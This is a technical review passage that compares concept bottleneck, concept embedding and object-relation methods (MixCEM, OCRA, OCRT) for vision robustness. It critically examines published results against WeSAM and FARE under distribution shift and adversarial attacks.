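### The disagreement about adversarial changes

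Researchers have disagreed about whether a bottleneck protects a classifier against adversarial perturbations. In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) found that small perturbations can change the predicted concepts without changing the label. They concluded that explicit concepts give attackers something new to target. Rasheed and colleagues (2024) found that bottleneck models classified images more accurately than ordinary networks under weak to moderate attacks. They suggested that a bottleneck filters out unimportant detail.

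Both findings can be true, because one concerns the concepts and the other concerns the labels. In the earlier stork example, "red beak" and "long legs" have the same weights, so an attack that swapped their scores of 0.4 and 0.1 would change the explanation but not the total for either class.

In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to reconcile the two results by separating geometric from semantic changes. They used an image generator that turns a vector of random numbers into a picture of a bird and has an intermediate layer of concepts, each on or off. A geometric change adds a little noise to the random numbers, which alters the picture gradually. A semantic change switches some of the concepts on or off before the generator finishes the picture.

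They compared a ResNet-50 classifier with a Post-hoc bottleneck built on the same network, and counted how often each one changed its prediction:

| Change to the picture | Plain classifier | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric, weakest | 27.1% | 31.4% |
| Geometric, medium | 74.6% | 76.6% |
| Geometric, strongest | 92.6% | 93.2% |
| 1 of 15 concepts switched | 42.7% | 45.0% |
| 5 of 15 concepts switched | 77.7% | 80.1% |
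| 10 of 15 concepts switched | 90.0% | 90.4% |

Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that the bottleneck changed its prediction more often at all nine strengths they tested, but the differences were small. Because one of nine comparisons may look significant by chance, they applied a stricter standard, and only the difference with five switched concepts remained significant. Even this result is uncertain, because it comes from five random samples of 200 generated pictures, and the same picture could appear in more than one sample. On RIVAL-10, a set of ten everyday categories, the two models behaved almost identically.

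A classifier can be right to change its prediction in this test. If five of a bird's 15 concepts change, the new picture may show a different species.

The differences were larger when Zhang, Hu and colleagues searched for the most harmful changes rather than choosing them at random. Under the stronger of two attacks on the random numbers, the plain classifier kept 8% of its original predictions and the bottleneck kept 23.5%. Attacks on the concepts changed more of the bottleneck's predictions. It kept 60.5% under the weaker attack, compared with 72% for the plain classifier, but the gap was only three points under the stronger one.

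This pattern fits the idea that a bottleneck filters out some harmful changes but also gives attackers a new target. It doesn't settle the original disagreement, which was about changes to the image itself. None of these attacks limits how much each pixel can change, so the results aren't comparable with FARE's.

The type of network matters too. Zhang, Hu and colleagues made RIVAL-10 harder by adding ten classes that resembled the original ones. With ResNet-50, the bottleneck then tended to change its prediction less often than the plain classifier under geometric changes. With DenseNet-161, the bottleneck changed its prediction more often than the plain classifier, at 10.0% compared with 6.7% under medium-strength changes.

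### Whether the scores follow the named attribute

A bottleneck that is no more accurate could still be useful if its concept scores describe the image well enough for a person to see why it failed. On CUB, researchers usually train with the same concept labels for every bird of a species, so a model can predict the concepts correctly by recognising the species and outputting its usual labels. Ordinary test images don't reveal this, since they show the same species with mostly the same attributes.

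*SUB* (Bader, Girrbach and colleagues, 2025) tested the scores on pictures of birds with one attribute swapped, such as a blue jay with a yellow crown. Image generators often draw an ordinary blue jay when given such a request. To prevent this, Bader and colleagues generated two pictures in parallel, one of the blue jay and one of a bird for which a yellow crown was easy to draw. They averaged the two wherever they were similar, reduced this averaging towards the end of generation and kept only the blue jay. A model that answers questions about images then filtered out the failures, and people checked samples of the rest. The final set has 38,400 pictures combining 33 species with 32 attributes.

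They tested standard bottlenecks and a concept embedding model (CEM), which represents each concept by a vector instead of a single score:

| | New attribute detected | Old attribute still predicted | Accuracy for these attributes on ordinary CUB images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck, concepts and head trained separately | 40.8% | 48.4% | 95.9% |
| Bottleneck, concepts and head trained together | 34.3% | 46.0% | 96.1% |
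| CEM | 45.7% | 12.8% | 77.9% |
| People | 94.0% | 3.2% | 79.4% |

Both standard bottlenecks score about 96% on ordinary images, but on altered images they predict the attribute that was removed more often than the one that replaced it. For the blue jay with a yellow crown, a bottleneck predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay. The CEM usually predicts correctly that the old attribute is absent, but it detects the new one less than half the time. People score low on ordinary CUB images because the labels for single photographs often differ from the label for the species.

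Models that take their concept scores from CLIP have a milder form of this problem. Bader and colleagues had CLIP choose the best match from a group of attributes, such as all the crown colours, or "none". CLIP ViT-L/14 chose the new attribute 45.5% of the time, compared with 9.3% expected by chance, but still chose the old one 26.8% of the time. SigLIP 2 chose the new attribute 40.0% of the time, compared with 92.4% for people. CLIP's scores therefore depend partly on what is visible and partly on what usually goes with the species, much as DCBM gave an ambulance a high score for "stethoscope".

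The pictures' artificial style may cause some of these errors. But Bader and colleagues used only species that a classifier trained on CUB recognised in 20 out of 20 generated pictures, so the style alone doesn't prevent recognition.

### Whether corrections still help

If a user notices a wrong concept score, correcting it should improve the prediction. In a standard bottleneck, once the user has corrected every concept, the head receives the same numbers for a noisy image as for a clean one, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues confirmed that accuracy on the two becomes the same. But the prediction then depends entirely on the user's description of the image, which on CUB covers 112 concepts.

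With only a quarter of these concepts, a standard bottleneck scored 56.5% on clean images, compared with 71.4% for an ordinary network. A CEM scored 74.4%, because its vectors can carry other information about the image. For each concept, it computes one vector for "present", c⁺(x), and one for "absent", c⁻(x), and mixes them according to the probability p that the concept is present:

c = p · c⁺(x) + (1 − p) · c⁻(x)

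A user who confirms a red beak sets p to 1, but the head then receives the vector c⁺(x), which still depends on the image. If the image is noisy, this vector may be unlike any the head received during training. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning. Even with every concept corrected, CEMs remained much less accurate on noisy images than on clean ones.

Their alternative, MixCEM, divides each vector into a fixed part c̄ and a part r(x) that depends on the image:

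c⁺(x) = c̄⁺ + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x)

The vector for "absent" has the same form. H(p) is the entropy of the concept prediction, which is 0 if the model is certain and 1 if p is 0.5. MixCEM keeps 92% of the image-dependent part at p = 0.99, 12% at p = 0.7, and none at p = 0.5. Noise usually makes the model less certain about the concepts, so the image-dependent part shrinks when it is most likely to harm the head's prediction. This may not help if the model is confidently wrong.

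Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues tested MixCEM with noise that turned up to 10% of the pixel values black or white. On AwA2, a set of animal photographs, with only a tenth of its concepts available, MixCEM was up to about 48% more accurate than a CEM after corrections. On clean images without corrections, MixCEM scored 88.7% and the CEM 90.1%.

They also proposed that, after concepts are corrected, a model should be at least as accurate as the best possible classifier that receives only the corrected concepts. On noisy images, MixCEM was usually near or above their estimate of that classifier's accuracy. It fell short on CIFAR-10 and briefly on CelebA, where the concept labels contain many errors.

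Corrections from a person improve MixCEM's accuracy much more than the CEM's, and most of its advantage appears only after them. Without corrections, and with a quarter of CUB's concepts, noise in 5% of the pixels reduced MixCEM's accuracy from 74.5% to 29.7%, while the CEM's fell to 24.1%.

Corrections also help when a familiar background disappears. In TravelingBirds, a version of CUB, each species has a typical background in the training images but not in the test images. When the concept list was incomplete and every listed concept was corrected, MixCEM was over ten points more accurate than IntCEM, a version of CEM trained to respond to corrections.

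In all these experiments, the corrections came from the datasets' concept labels, and Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues chose at random which ones to apply. Real users would have to find the wrong scores themselves and might make mistakes. If noise hides a bird's beak from both the user and the model, nobody can correct the beak's score, and MixCEM may still pass misleading information about the beak to the head.

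## Combining objects, concepts and relations in one method

Slots and concept scores describe the parts of an image one at a time. A relation describes how two parts compare or how they are positioned, such as two objects having the same shape or a cow being in front of a fence. The main reason to add relations to a model is that they may survive a shift that changes how every part looks. OCRT (Object-Concept-Relation Triad) combines objects, concepts and relations and passes the result to SAM or CLIP. It scores higher than WeSAM and FARE in all of its published comparisons with them, but other changes made at the same time could explain much of the gain.

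### Why relations might survive a change in appearance

Suppose a cow and a calf have the feature vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), so their cosine similarity is 0.96. If a new drawing style rotated every feature vector by 90 degrees, they would become (−0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), with a cosine similarity of still 0.96. A classifier that compares the cow with a fixed text vector of (0.6, 0.8) would do much worse, because that similarity would fall from 0.96 to 0.28.

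Real shifts rarely change all vectors in the same way. Blur may degrade a small object's vector more than a large one's, which changes the comparison between them.

The argument also requires the answer to depend on relations. A cow and a horse in the same pasture have much the same relations to the grass and the fence, so a classifier still has to use the animal's appearance to tell them apart. Relations can even be spurious cues. "Standing on grass" relates a cow to its background, and it no longer holds when the cow is on a beach.

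### A test with unseen objects

Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023), in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*, tested the argument on puzzles whose answers depend only on relations. Their model, OCRA, first divides the image into slots and separates each slot into a feature vector z and a position vector m. For every pair of slots k and l, it then computes

r = (z_k W · z_l W) u + m_k P + m_l P,

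where W, u and P are learned weights. The dot product in brackets is a single number that measures how similar the two objects are. A transformer reads these pair vectors and chooses the answer. It learns where the objects are and how similar they are, but not what either of them looks like. Researchers call this restriction a relational bottleneck.

The puzzles used 100 printed characters. In the easiest version, all 100 appeared in training. In the hardest, the models trained on puzzles made from five characters and had to solve puzzles made from the other 95. Webb and colleagues compared OCRA with a model that passes the same slots directly to a transformer:

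| Task | OCRA, 100 characters in training | Slots alone, 100 characters | OCRA, 5 characters | Slots alone, 5 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are two objects the same? | 97.3% | 98.5% | 88.0% | 68.5% |
| Find the pair with the same relation | 99.9% | 99.7% | 85.3% | 74.0% |
| Complete a set of three | 98.9% | 99.5% | 86.4% | 60.6% |
| Complete a pattern such as ABA | 99.0% | 99.4% | 92.8% | 78.3% |

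OCRA's lead is specific to new characters, since the two models are about equally accurate on familiar ones. For the first task, the hardest version had 40 training puzzles instead of 18,810, so part of the fall in accuracy comes from a lack of data. But on the pattern task, the numbers of training puzzles were similar (8,640 and 10,000), and OCRA still led by more than 14 points.

Both the slots and the bottleneck contributed to OCRA's performance. On the pattern task with new characters, OCRA scored 84.4% when Webb and colleagues replaced the slots with a 4 by 4 grid of image patches, and 76.6% when they kept the slots but replaced the dot product with a network that could pass on the objects' features.

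The advantage is less consistent in rendered 3D scenes. The models were trained on small and medium rubber cubes in four colours, then tested on large metal spheres and cylinders in four other colours. OCRA scored 93.3% on finding the matching pair, compared with 87.5% for slots alone, but on completing the pattern OCRA scored 77.1% and slots alone scored 78.8%. OCRA compares every pair of objects, so 6 objects require 15 comparisons and 50 objects require 1,225. *Slot Abstractors* (2024) notes that OCRA doesn't scale to scenes with many objects and can handle only one kind of relation at a time.

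These puzzles suit the argument unusually well because their rules are designed not to depend on appearance, whereas recognising or outlining an object in a photograph depends on it.

### Relations in photographs of bad weather

In *VFM4SDG*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested relations on object detection, the task of drawing a box around each object and naming it. They trained a detector on street scenes in clear daylight and tested it at night, in fog and in rain. As they made the images harder, the detector missed more objects but seldom confused one class with another. They suggest that bad weather makes objects less distinct from their background in the detector's features, and that DINOv3's features preserve this distinction better.

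They therefore trained the detector to reproduce DINOv3's relations. If zᵢ is the vector of patch i, scaled to length one, the relation between patches i and j is

Sᵢⱼ = zᵢ · zⱼ.

An additional loss penalises differences between the detector's table of these cosines and DINOv3's. The detector's features can differ from DINOv3's as long as the similarities between patches match.

In a second change, they let the detector read DINOv3's features directly, both the patch vectors of the current image and an average vector for each class. The scores below are mean average precision (mAP), a measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms:

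| Detector | Clear daylight | Average over night, fog and two kinds of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.1 | 38.2 |
| With DINOv3's relations | 68.8 | 40.0 |
| With DINOv3's features | 70.8 | 45.3 |
| With both | 71.0 | 45.8 |

Under shift, DINOv3 features alone add 7.1 points and relations alone add 1.8. Relations add only 0.5 points when the detector already uses the features. Extra network size doesn't explain the gain from the features, because adding two attention layers without DINOv3 raised the average over all five conditions only from 44.2 to 44.3.

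The experiment by Zhang and colleagues supports a small benefit from relations and a much larger one from pretrained dense features. They concluded that relations transfer better than features, comparing an average of 50.8 over the five conditions for training the detector to copy relations with at most 49.4 for training it to copy features. However, 50.8 is the score of the complete method, which also uses DINOv3's features directly. The relation loss alone reaches 45.8. The relations come from ordinary patch vectors, without any explicit division into objects.

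### From SlotSAM to OCRT

OCRT grew out of SlotSAM, a simpler method that used objects alone. Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) introduced SlotSAM in *Bootstrap Segmentation Foundation Model under Distribution Shift via Object-Centric Learning*. It divides the output of SAM's image encoder into slots, which a small network combines into a single vector, the object token. This token joins the few that SAM's mask decoder already uses and exchanges information with them through attention. SlotSAM also gives the decoder fine detail from an early layer of the encoder to sharpen mask edges.

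Tang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *OCRT*, replaced the object token with relation tokens, which they compute in five steps:

1. Slot Attention divides the encoder's patch vectors z among K slots. As in DINOSAUR, a decoder rebuilds the patch vectors from the slots and produces a mask mₖ for each slot.
2. The concept for slot k is the grid of patch vectors multiplied by that mask: cₖ = z ⊙ mₖ.
3. Each concept gets an importance weight, ωₖ = (1/K) · Σⱼ cos(cₖ, cⱼ), with the sum taken over all K concepts. OCRT keeps the concepts with the highest weights and suppresses the rest.
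4. The slots become the nodes of a graph, and the number of connections of each node is proportional to its weight. Each node then collects information from its neighbours.
5. After the last round of this exchange, OCRT converts the nodes into relation tokens. It adds them to the tokens in SAM's mask decoder or CLIP's image encoder.

In step 4, the new vector of node o is

z_o(new) = (1/C) · Σ exp(sim(o′, o)) · z_o′, with the sum taken over the neighbours o′.

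Here sim is a similarity measure, such as the cosine, and C normalizes the result. If a node has two neighbours with cosines of 0.96 and 0.28, their weights are 2.61 and 1.32, so the first supplies 66% of the new vector and the second 34%.

OCRA's bottleneck passes on the similarity between two objects but not their features, whereas OCRT's graph uses the similarity to decide how to mix the features and then passes on the mixture. If a change of style alters the features, it alters the relation tokens too. OCRA's success with unseen characters is therefore weak evidence for OCRT.

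OCRT's concepts also have no names. Each is a masked region of the encoder's output, so users can't read or correct it as they could in a concept bottleneck model. The argument that a red beak stays red in a painting doesn't apply to these concepts either.

Tang and colleagues justify the concepts as a subset of factors whose distribution stays the same, even when objects are distributed differently in training and in use. But they compute the importance weights from similarities within a single image. The formula doesn't compare training images with images from another domain, so a high weight is no evidence that a concept's distribution is stable.

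### What the importance weights measure

A concept gets a high weight if it resembles the other concepts in the image. Suppose that a picture contains grass, a hedge and a cow, and that each concept can be summarised by a vector with two entries:

| Concept | Vector | Cosine with grass | Cosine with hedge | Cosine with cow | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.96 | 0 | 0.65 |
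| Hedge | (0.96, 0.28) | 0.96 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.75 |
| Cow | (0, 1) | 0 | 0.28 | 1 | 0.43 |

The cow gets the lowest weight because it is unlike everything else. If OCRT kept two of these three concepts, it would suppress the cow. In the graph, the cow would get 23% of the connections and the hedge 41%. The formula doesn't use the user's prompt, so this would happen even if the user had clicked on the cow.

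This can be appropriate when the unusual part is a reflection or a shadow, but it is the wrong choice for a single polyp in the bowel or one animal in a field, where most slots may cover similar pieces of background.

The example assumes that OCRT first summarises each concept as one vector, which the published formula doesn't specify. Each concept is a whole grid of patch vectors, and all the concepts come from the same grid. If the cosine treats the grid as one long list of numbers, the dot product of two concepts is

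Σᵢ mₖ(i) · mⱼ(i) · ‖zᵢ‖²,

which depends on how much the two masks overlap and not on whether the regions look alike. Two slots with perfectly separate masks would have a cosine of 0 even if both covered grass. The highest weights would then go to slots with blurred masks that overlap many others.

In the SAM experiments, OCRT keeps seven of its eight concepts, so a bad choice suppresses at most one slot, but this limits how much irrelevant material it can remove. Tang and colleagues report that the selection improves results, but they don't compare it with dropping a random slot, which would test whether the weights identify the right one.

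### OCRT compared with WeSAM

The segmentation tests use seven of WeSAM's datasets and the same three kinds of prompt. The table gives OCRT's gain over WeSAM in mIoU points, according to OCRT's own results:

| Images | Boxes | Points | Polygons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs (COCO) | 1.4 | 3.3 | 4.8 |
| Everyday photographs (Pascal VOC) | 3.4 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Polyps (Kvasir-SEG) | 4.5 | 9.5 | 22.5 |
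| Skin lesions (ISIC) | 3.8 | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| Camouflaged objects (CAMO) | 2.9 | 8.3 | 8.1 |
| Camouflaged animals (COD10K) | 2.5 | 0.4 | 5.6 |
| Cluttered objects for robots (OCID) | 0.3 | 0.8 | 9.5 |

The median gain is 4.5 points. OCRT usually helps most with polygons and least with boxes, which fits the idea that more information about objects can make up for a rough prompt.

The largest gain, on polyp images with polygon prompts, is also the least certain. OCRT scored 89.9 there and WeSAM 67.4. When WeSAM's developers repeated that test in 2025, the original SAM scored 22 points higher than before. Slightly different polygons could account for much of OCRT's lead, and the test set has only 166 images.

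The comparison on COCO depends on which WeSAM scores are used. OCRT's table gives WeSAM 77.3 with boxes, 60.5 with points and 70.8 with polygons. *Improving the Generalization of Segmentation Foundation Model under Distribution Shift* gives 80.1, 62.1 and 72.3. Against the second set, OCRT is 1.4 points behind with box prompts but leads by 1.7 with point prompts and 3.3 with polygon prompts. The 2025 repeat gave WeSAM 77.7 with boxes, closer to OCRT's figure. The two papers give the same WeSAM scores on the other six datasets.

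### How much the concepts and relations add

SlotSAM used the same datasets and prompts, so its results indicate what objects achieve without concepts or a graph. These are average mIoU scores over the seven datasets:

| Method | Boxes | Points | Polygons |
|---|---|---|---|
| WeSAM | 79.5 | 69.7 | 66.6 |
| SlotSAM | 81.9 | 72.7 | 72.0 |
| OCRT | 82.2 | 74.3 | 75.5 |
| SAM fine-tuned on true masks | 82.7 | 78.4 | 74.0 |

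SlotSAM already achieves about two thirds of OCRT's average gain over WeSAM. OCRT's median lead over SlotSAM is only 0.7 points, and it scores lower in 7 of the 21 comparisons. Its average lead is larger, at 1.8 points, mainly because it gains 10.3 and 7.3 points with polygon prompts on the polyp and robot images. The concepts and the graph therefore add little in most tests and a lot in a few, though this estimate is rough because the two methods may also differ in other ways.

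Further evidence comes from replacing the graph. The supplement to *OCRT* tests three other ways of choosing the connections:

| Graph | Median loss compared with OCRT, in points | Comparisons in which it beats OCRT |
|---|---|---|
| Every node connected to all nodes in its search area | 0.8 | 4 of 21 |
| The same number of neighbours for every node | 0.8 | 2 of 21 |
| Connections wherever similarity passes a threshold | 2.1 | 0 of 21 |

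The fully connected version does not use importance to choose connections, yet it gains about 4.5 points over WeSAM on average, compared with 5.4 for OCRT. The threshold version does worst even though, like OCRT, it allows the number of connections to vary from node to node, so this flexibility is not enough to improve the results. Choosing connections by importance may help slightly, but differences of about one point could also come from random variation between training runs.

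Tang and colleagues also report that performance rose at each step as they added objects, concepts and relations. This is useful evidence that the added modules help, but each step also makes the network larger, so it doesn't show that representing objects and relations caused the improvement.

### Why OCRT beats SAM trained on true masks

OCRT scores higher than SAM fine-tuned on true masks in 10 of the 21 comparisons, although it learns from boxes, points or polygons. This result needs an explanation, because better labels should normally produce a better model.

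The fully supervised scores come from the WeSAM paper, which fine-tuned SAM's image encoder with LoRA. That model has no slots, relation tokens or additional detail from the encoder's early layers. It is an upper limit for WeSAM, which has the same architecture, but not for OCRT. The upper limit for OCRT would be OCRT trained on true masks. SlotSAM also beats the supervised model in 8 of the 21 comparisons, so relations aren't needed to beat it.

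The way OCRT updates its anchor may matter more, because WeSAM's anchor never changes. OCRT's model learns to match the anchor's masks:

loss = BCE(M, M_anchor) + D(M, M_anchor)

BCE is binary cross-entropy, which penalises wrong probabilities pixel by pixel, and D is one minus the Dice score, as in WeSAM. After every epoch (one pass through the training images), OCRT checks the model on a validation set. If the model has improved, its weights replace the anchor's.

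Tang and colleagues measured this improvement for SlotSAM by mIoU, which requires true masks. The OCRT paper describes the same procedure but doesn't name the measure. True masks therefore probably help determine which changes become permanent. They don't enter the loss, but using them this way can steer training away from the accumulated errors that made plain self-training fail in WeSAM.

WeSAM's training procedure doesn't use such a check, so the comparison isn't equal. The published dataset splits contain only training and test images, and neither the SlotSAM paper nor the OCRT paper explains where the validation images come from. If they overlapped with the test images, the scores would be too high. A fair test would give WeSAM the same validation masks and let it update its anchor the same way.

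OCRT also increases the model's size from 93.88 to 112.14 million parameters, according to the supplement (where the unit is given as megabytes). One pass takes 782 billion arithmetic operations instead of 521 billion, or 50% more, and the time per image rises from 0.06 to 0.08 seconds. Training includes 400 epochs to learn the slots and 50 to learn the relations. None of the published ablations adds modules of similar size without slots or a graph, a test that Zhang and colleagues ran for their detector using plain attention layers.

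### The number of slots

The main *OCRT* paper concludes that the method is insensitive to its settings, including the number of slots. But the supplement describes the number of slots as an unsolved problem that significantly affects performance.

The supplement illustrates this with 2, 4, 8 and 16 slots. On everyday photographs, both 8 and 16 slots found meaningful regions, and 16 divided a train into its carriages. On medical images with a single object, a large number of slots split the image into small patches of texture. On images of camouflaged objects, 2 or 4 slots were too few, and with 8 the masks partly followed fixed positions in the image instead of its content. With 16, some slots picked out the objects.

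The SAM experiments used eight slots for every dataset. OCRT gained 2.9 to 8.3 points over WeSAM on CAMO even though its slots separated such scenes poorly. Some of that gain may therefore come from the extra modules or the anchor updates, which could help even if the slots don't correspond to objects.

The best number of slots can also depend on how many images are labelled. *Weakly Supervised Concept Learning for Object-centric Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained slot models to predict named properties of objects. When only 1% of its 70,000 images had labels, a model that used one slot for the whole image, instead of dividing it into objects, did badly. The single-slot model did best once at least 15% of the images had labels.

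### OCRT compared with FARE

For CLIP, OCRT uses FARE's training method and adds relation tokens to the image encoder's other tokens. Tang and colleagues trained on ImageNet without labels and tested on ImageNet and 13 other datasets.

The averages in their table aren't comparable. Those for FARE and TeCoA come from Schlarmann and colleagues, who left ImageNet out because it supplied the training images. OCRT's averages include ImageNet, on which all these models score above their average for the other datasets. Leaving it out for both methods gives these results, with gains calculated before rounding:

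| Test | FARE | OCRT | Gain in points | Gain in OCRT's table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images, trained at 4/255 | 61.1% | 62.3% | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Attack at 2/255, trained at 2/255 | 43.1% | 45.1% | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Attack at 4/255, trained at 4/255 | 32.4% | 33.2% | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The corrected gain at 2/255 is larger than the published one because OCRT's table subtracts TeCoA's average instead of FARE's, which is lower. The table also omits FARE trained at 4/255, which scores 45.9% under the 2/255 attack, slightly more than OCRT trained at 2/255. Training at 4/255 lowers FARE's accuracy on clean images by about six points, so a full comparison would also need the clean accuracy of OCRT trained at 2/255, which the table doesn't give.

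OCRT scores higher than FARE on every dataset in all three tests, but often by very little. The attacks used 1,000 images per dataset, and OCRT's lead at 4/255 is one image on aircraft and two on cars. The results don't include repeated training runs, which would show how much the scores vary.

### Whether the attack reached the relation tokens

A gain of one or two points under attack means little if the attack is weaker against OCRT than against FARE. According to the supplement, the experiments used two standard versions of projected gradient descent with 100 steps each, the same as for FARE. The supplement describes no attack designed for OCRT's slots or graph.

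OCRT adds several parts that could obstruct the attacker's calculation, whereas FARE changes only the encoder's weights. The slots start from random vectors, so the best perturbation for one run may be less effective in the next. Keeping the seven highest weights and choosing neighbours in the graph are all-or-nothing decisions, so an attacker can't use gradients to find which small change to the pixels would reverse them. An attacker who knows how OCRT works would average over several random starts and replace these decisions with smooth approximations.

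The paper and its supplement also leave unclear whether OCRT's relation tokens come from the clean image or the attacked one during testing. The training formula lists the attacked image and the relation tokens as separate inputs, and the attacker searches only over the image. Tokens from the clean image would give the model information that a real attacker would have corrupted. The test is much more convincing if OCRT recomputes the tokens from the attacked image and the attack follows the calculation through the slots and the graph.

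Even if the gain held up under a sound attack, relations might not be its cause. A simple control would be FARE with the same number of learned tokens added, but without slots or a graph.

### Clean images and vision-language models

On clean images, OCRT, which uses relation tokens, recovers part of the accuracy that CLIP loses in adversarial fine-tuning, but still scores below the original CLIP. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, the original CLIP scores 87.9%, FARE trained at 4/255 scores 80.2% and OCRT scores 83.5%. On ImageNet-Sketch, the scores are 59.6%, 56.7% and 58.4%, in the same order. These results don't support the claim that relations make CLIP more robust to a change of style.

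Tang and colleagues also used the encoder in LLaVA, the vision-language model from the FARE experiments. They scored captions of COCO images with CIDEr, which compares a caption with captions written by people and can exceed 100. With training at 4/255, OCRT raised the score from 102.4 to 105.0 on clean images and from 40.9 to 42.4 under attack at 4/255. On POPE's questions about which objects are present, OCRT scored 77.6 and FARE 76.3, while the original CLIP encoder scored 84.5. The gains are again consistent but small, and they have the same possible explanations as the gains in classification.

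No independent group seems to have published a replication of OCRT by late 2026. Six of its 21 gains over WeSAM are smaller than three points, about as much as WeSAM's scores varied between papers.
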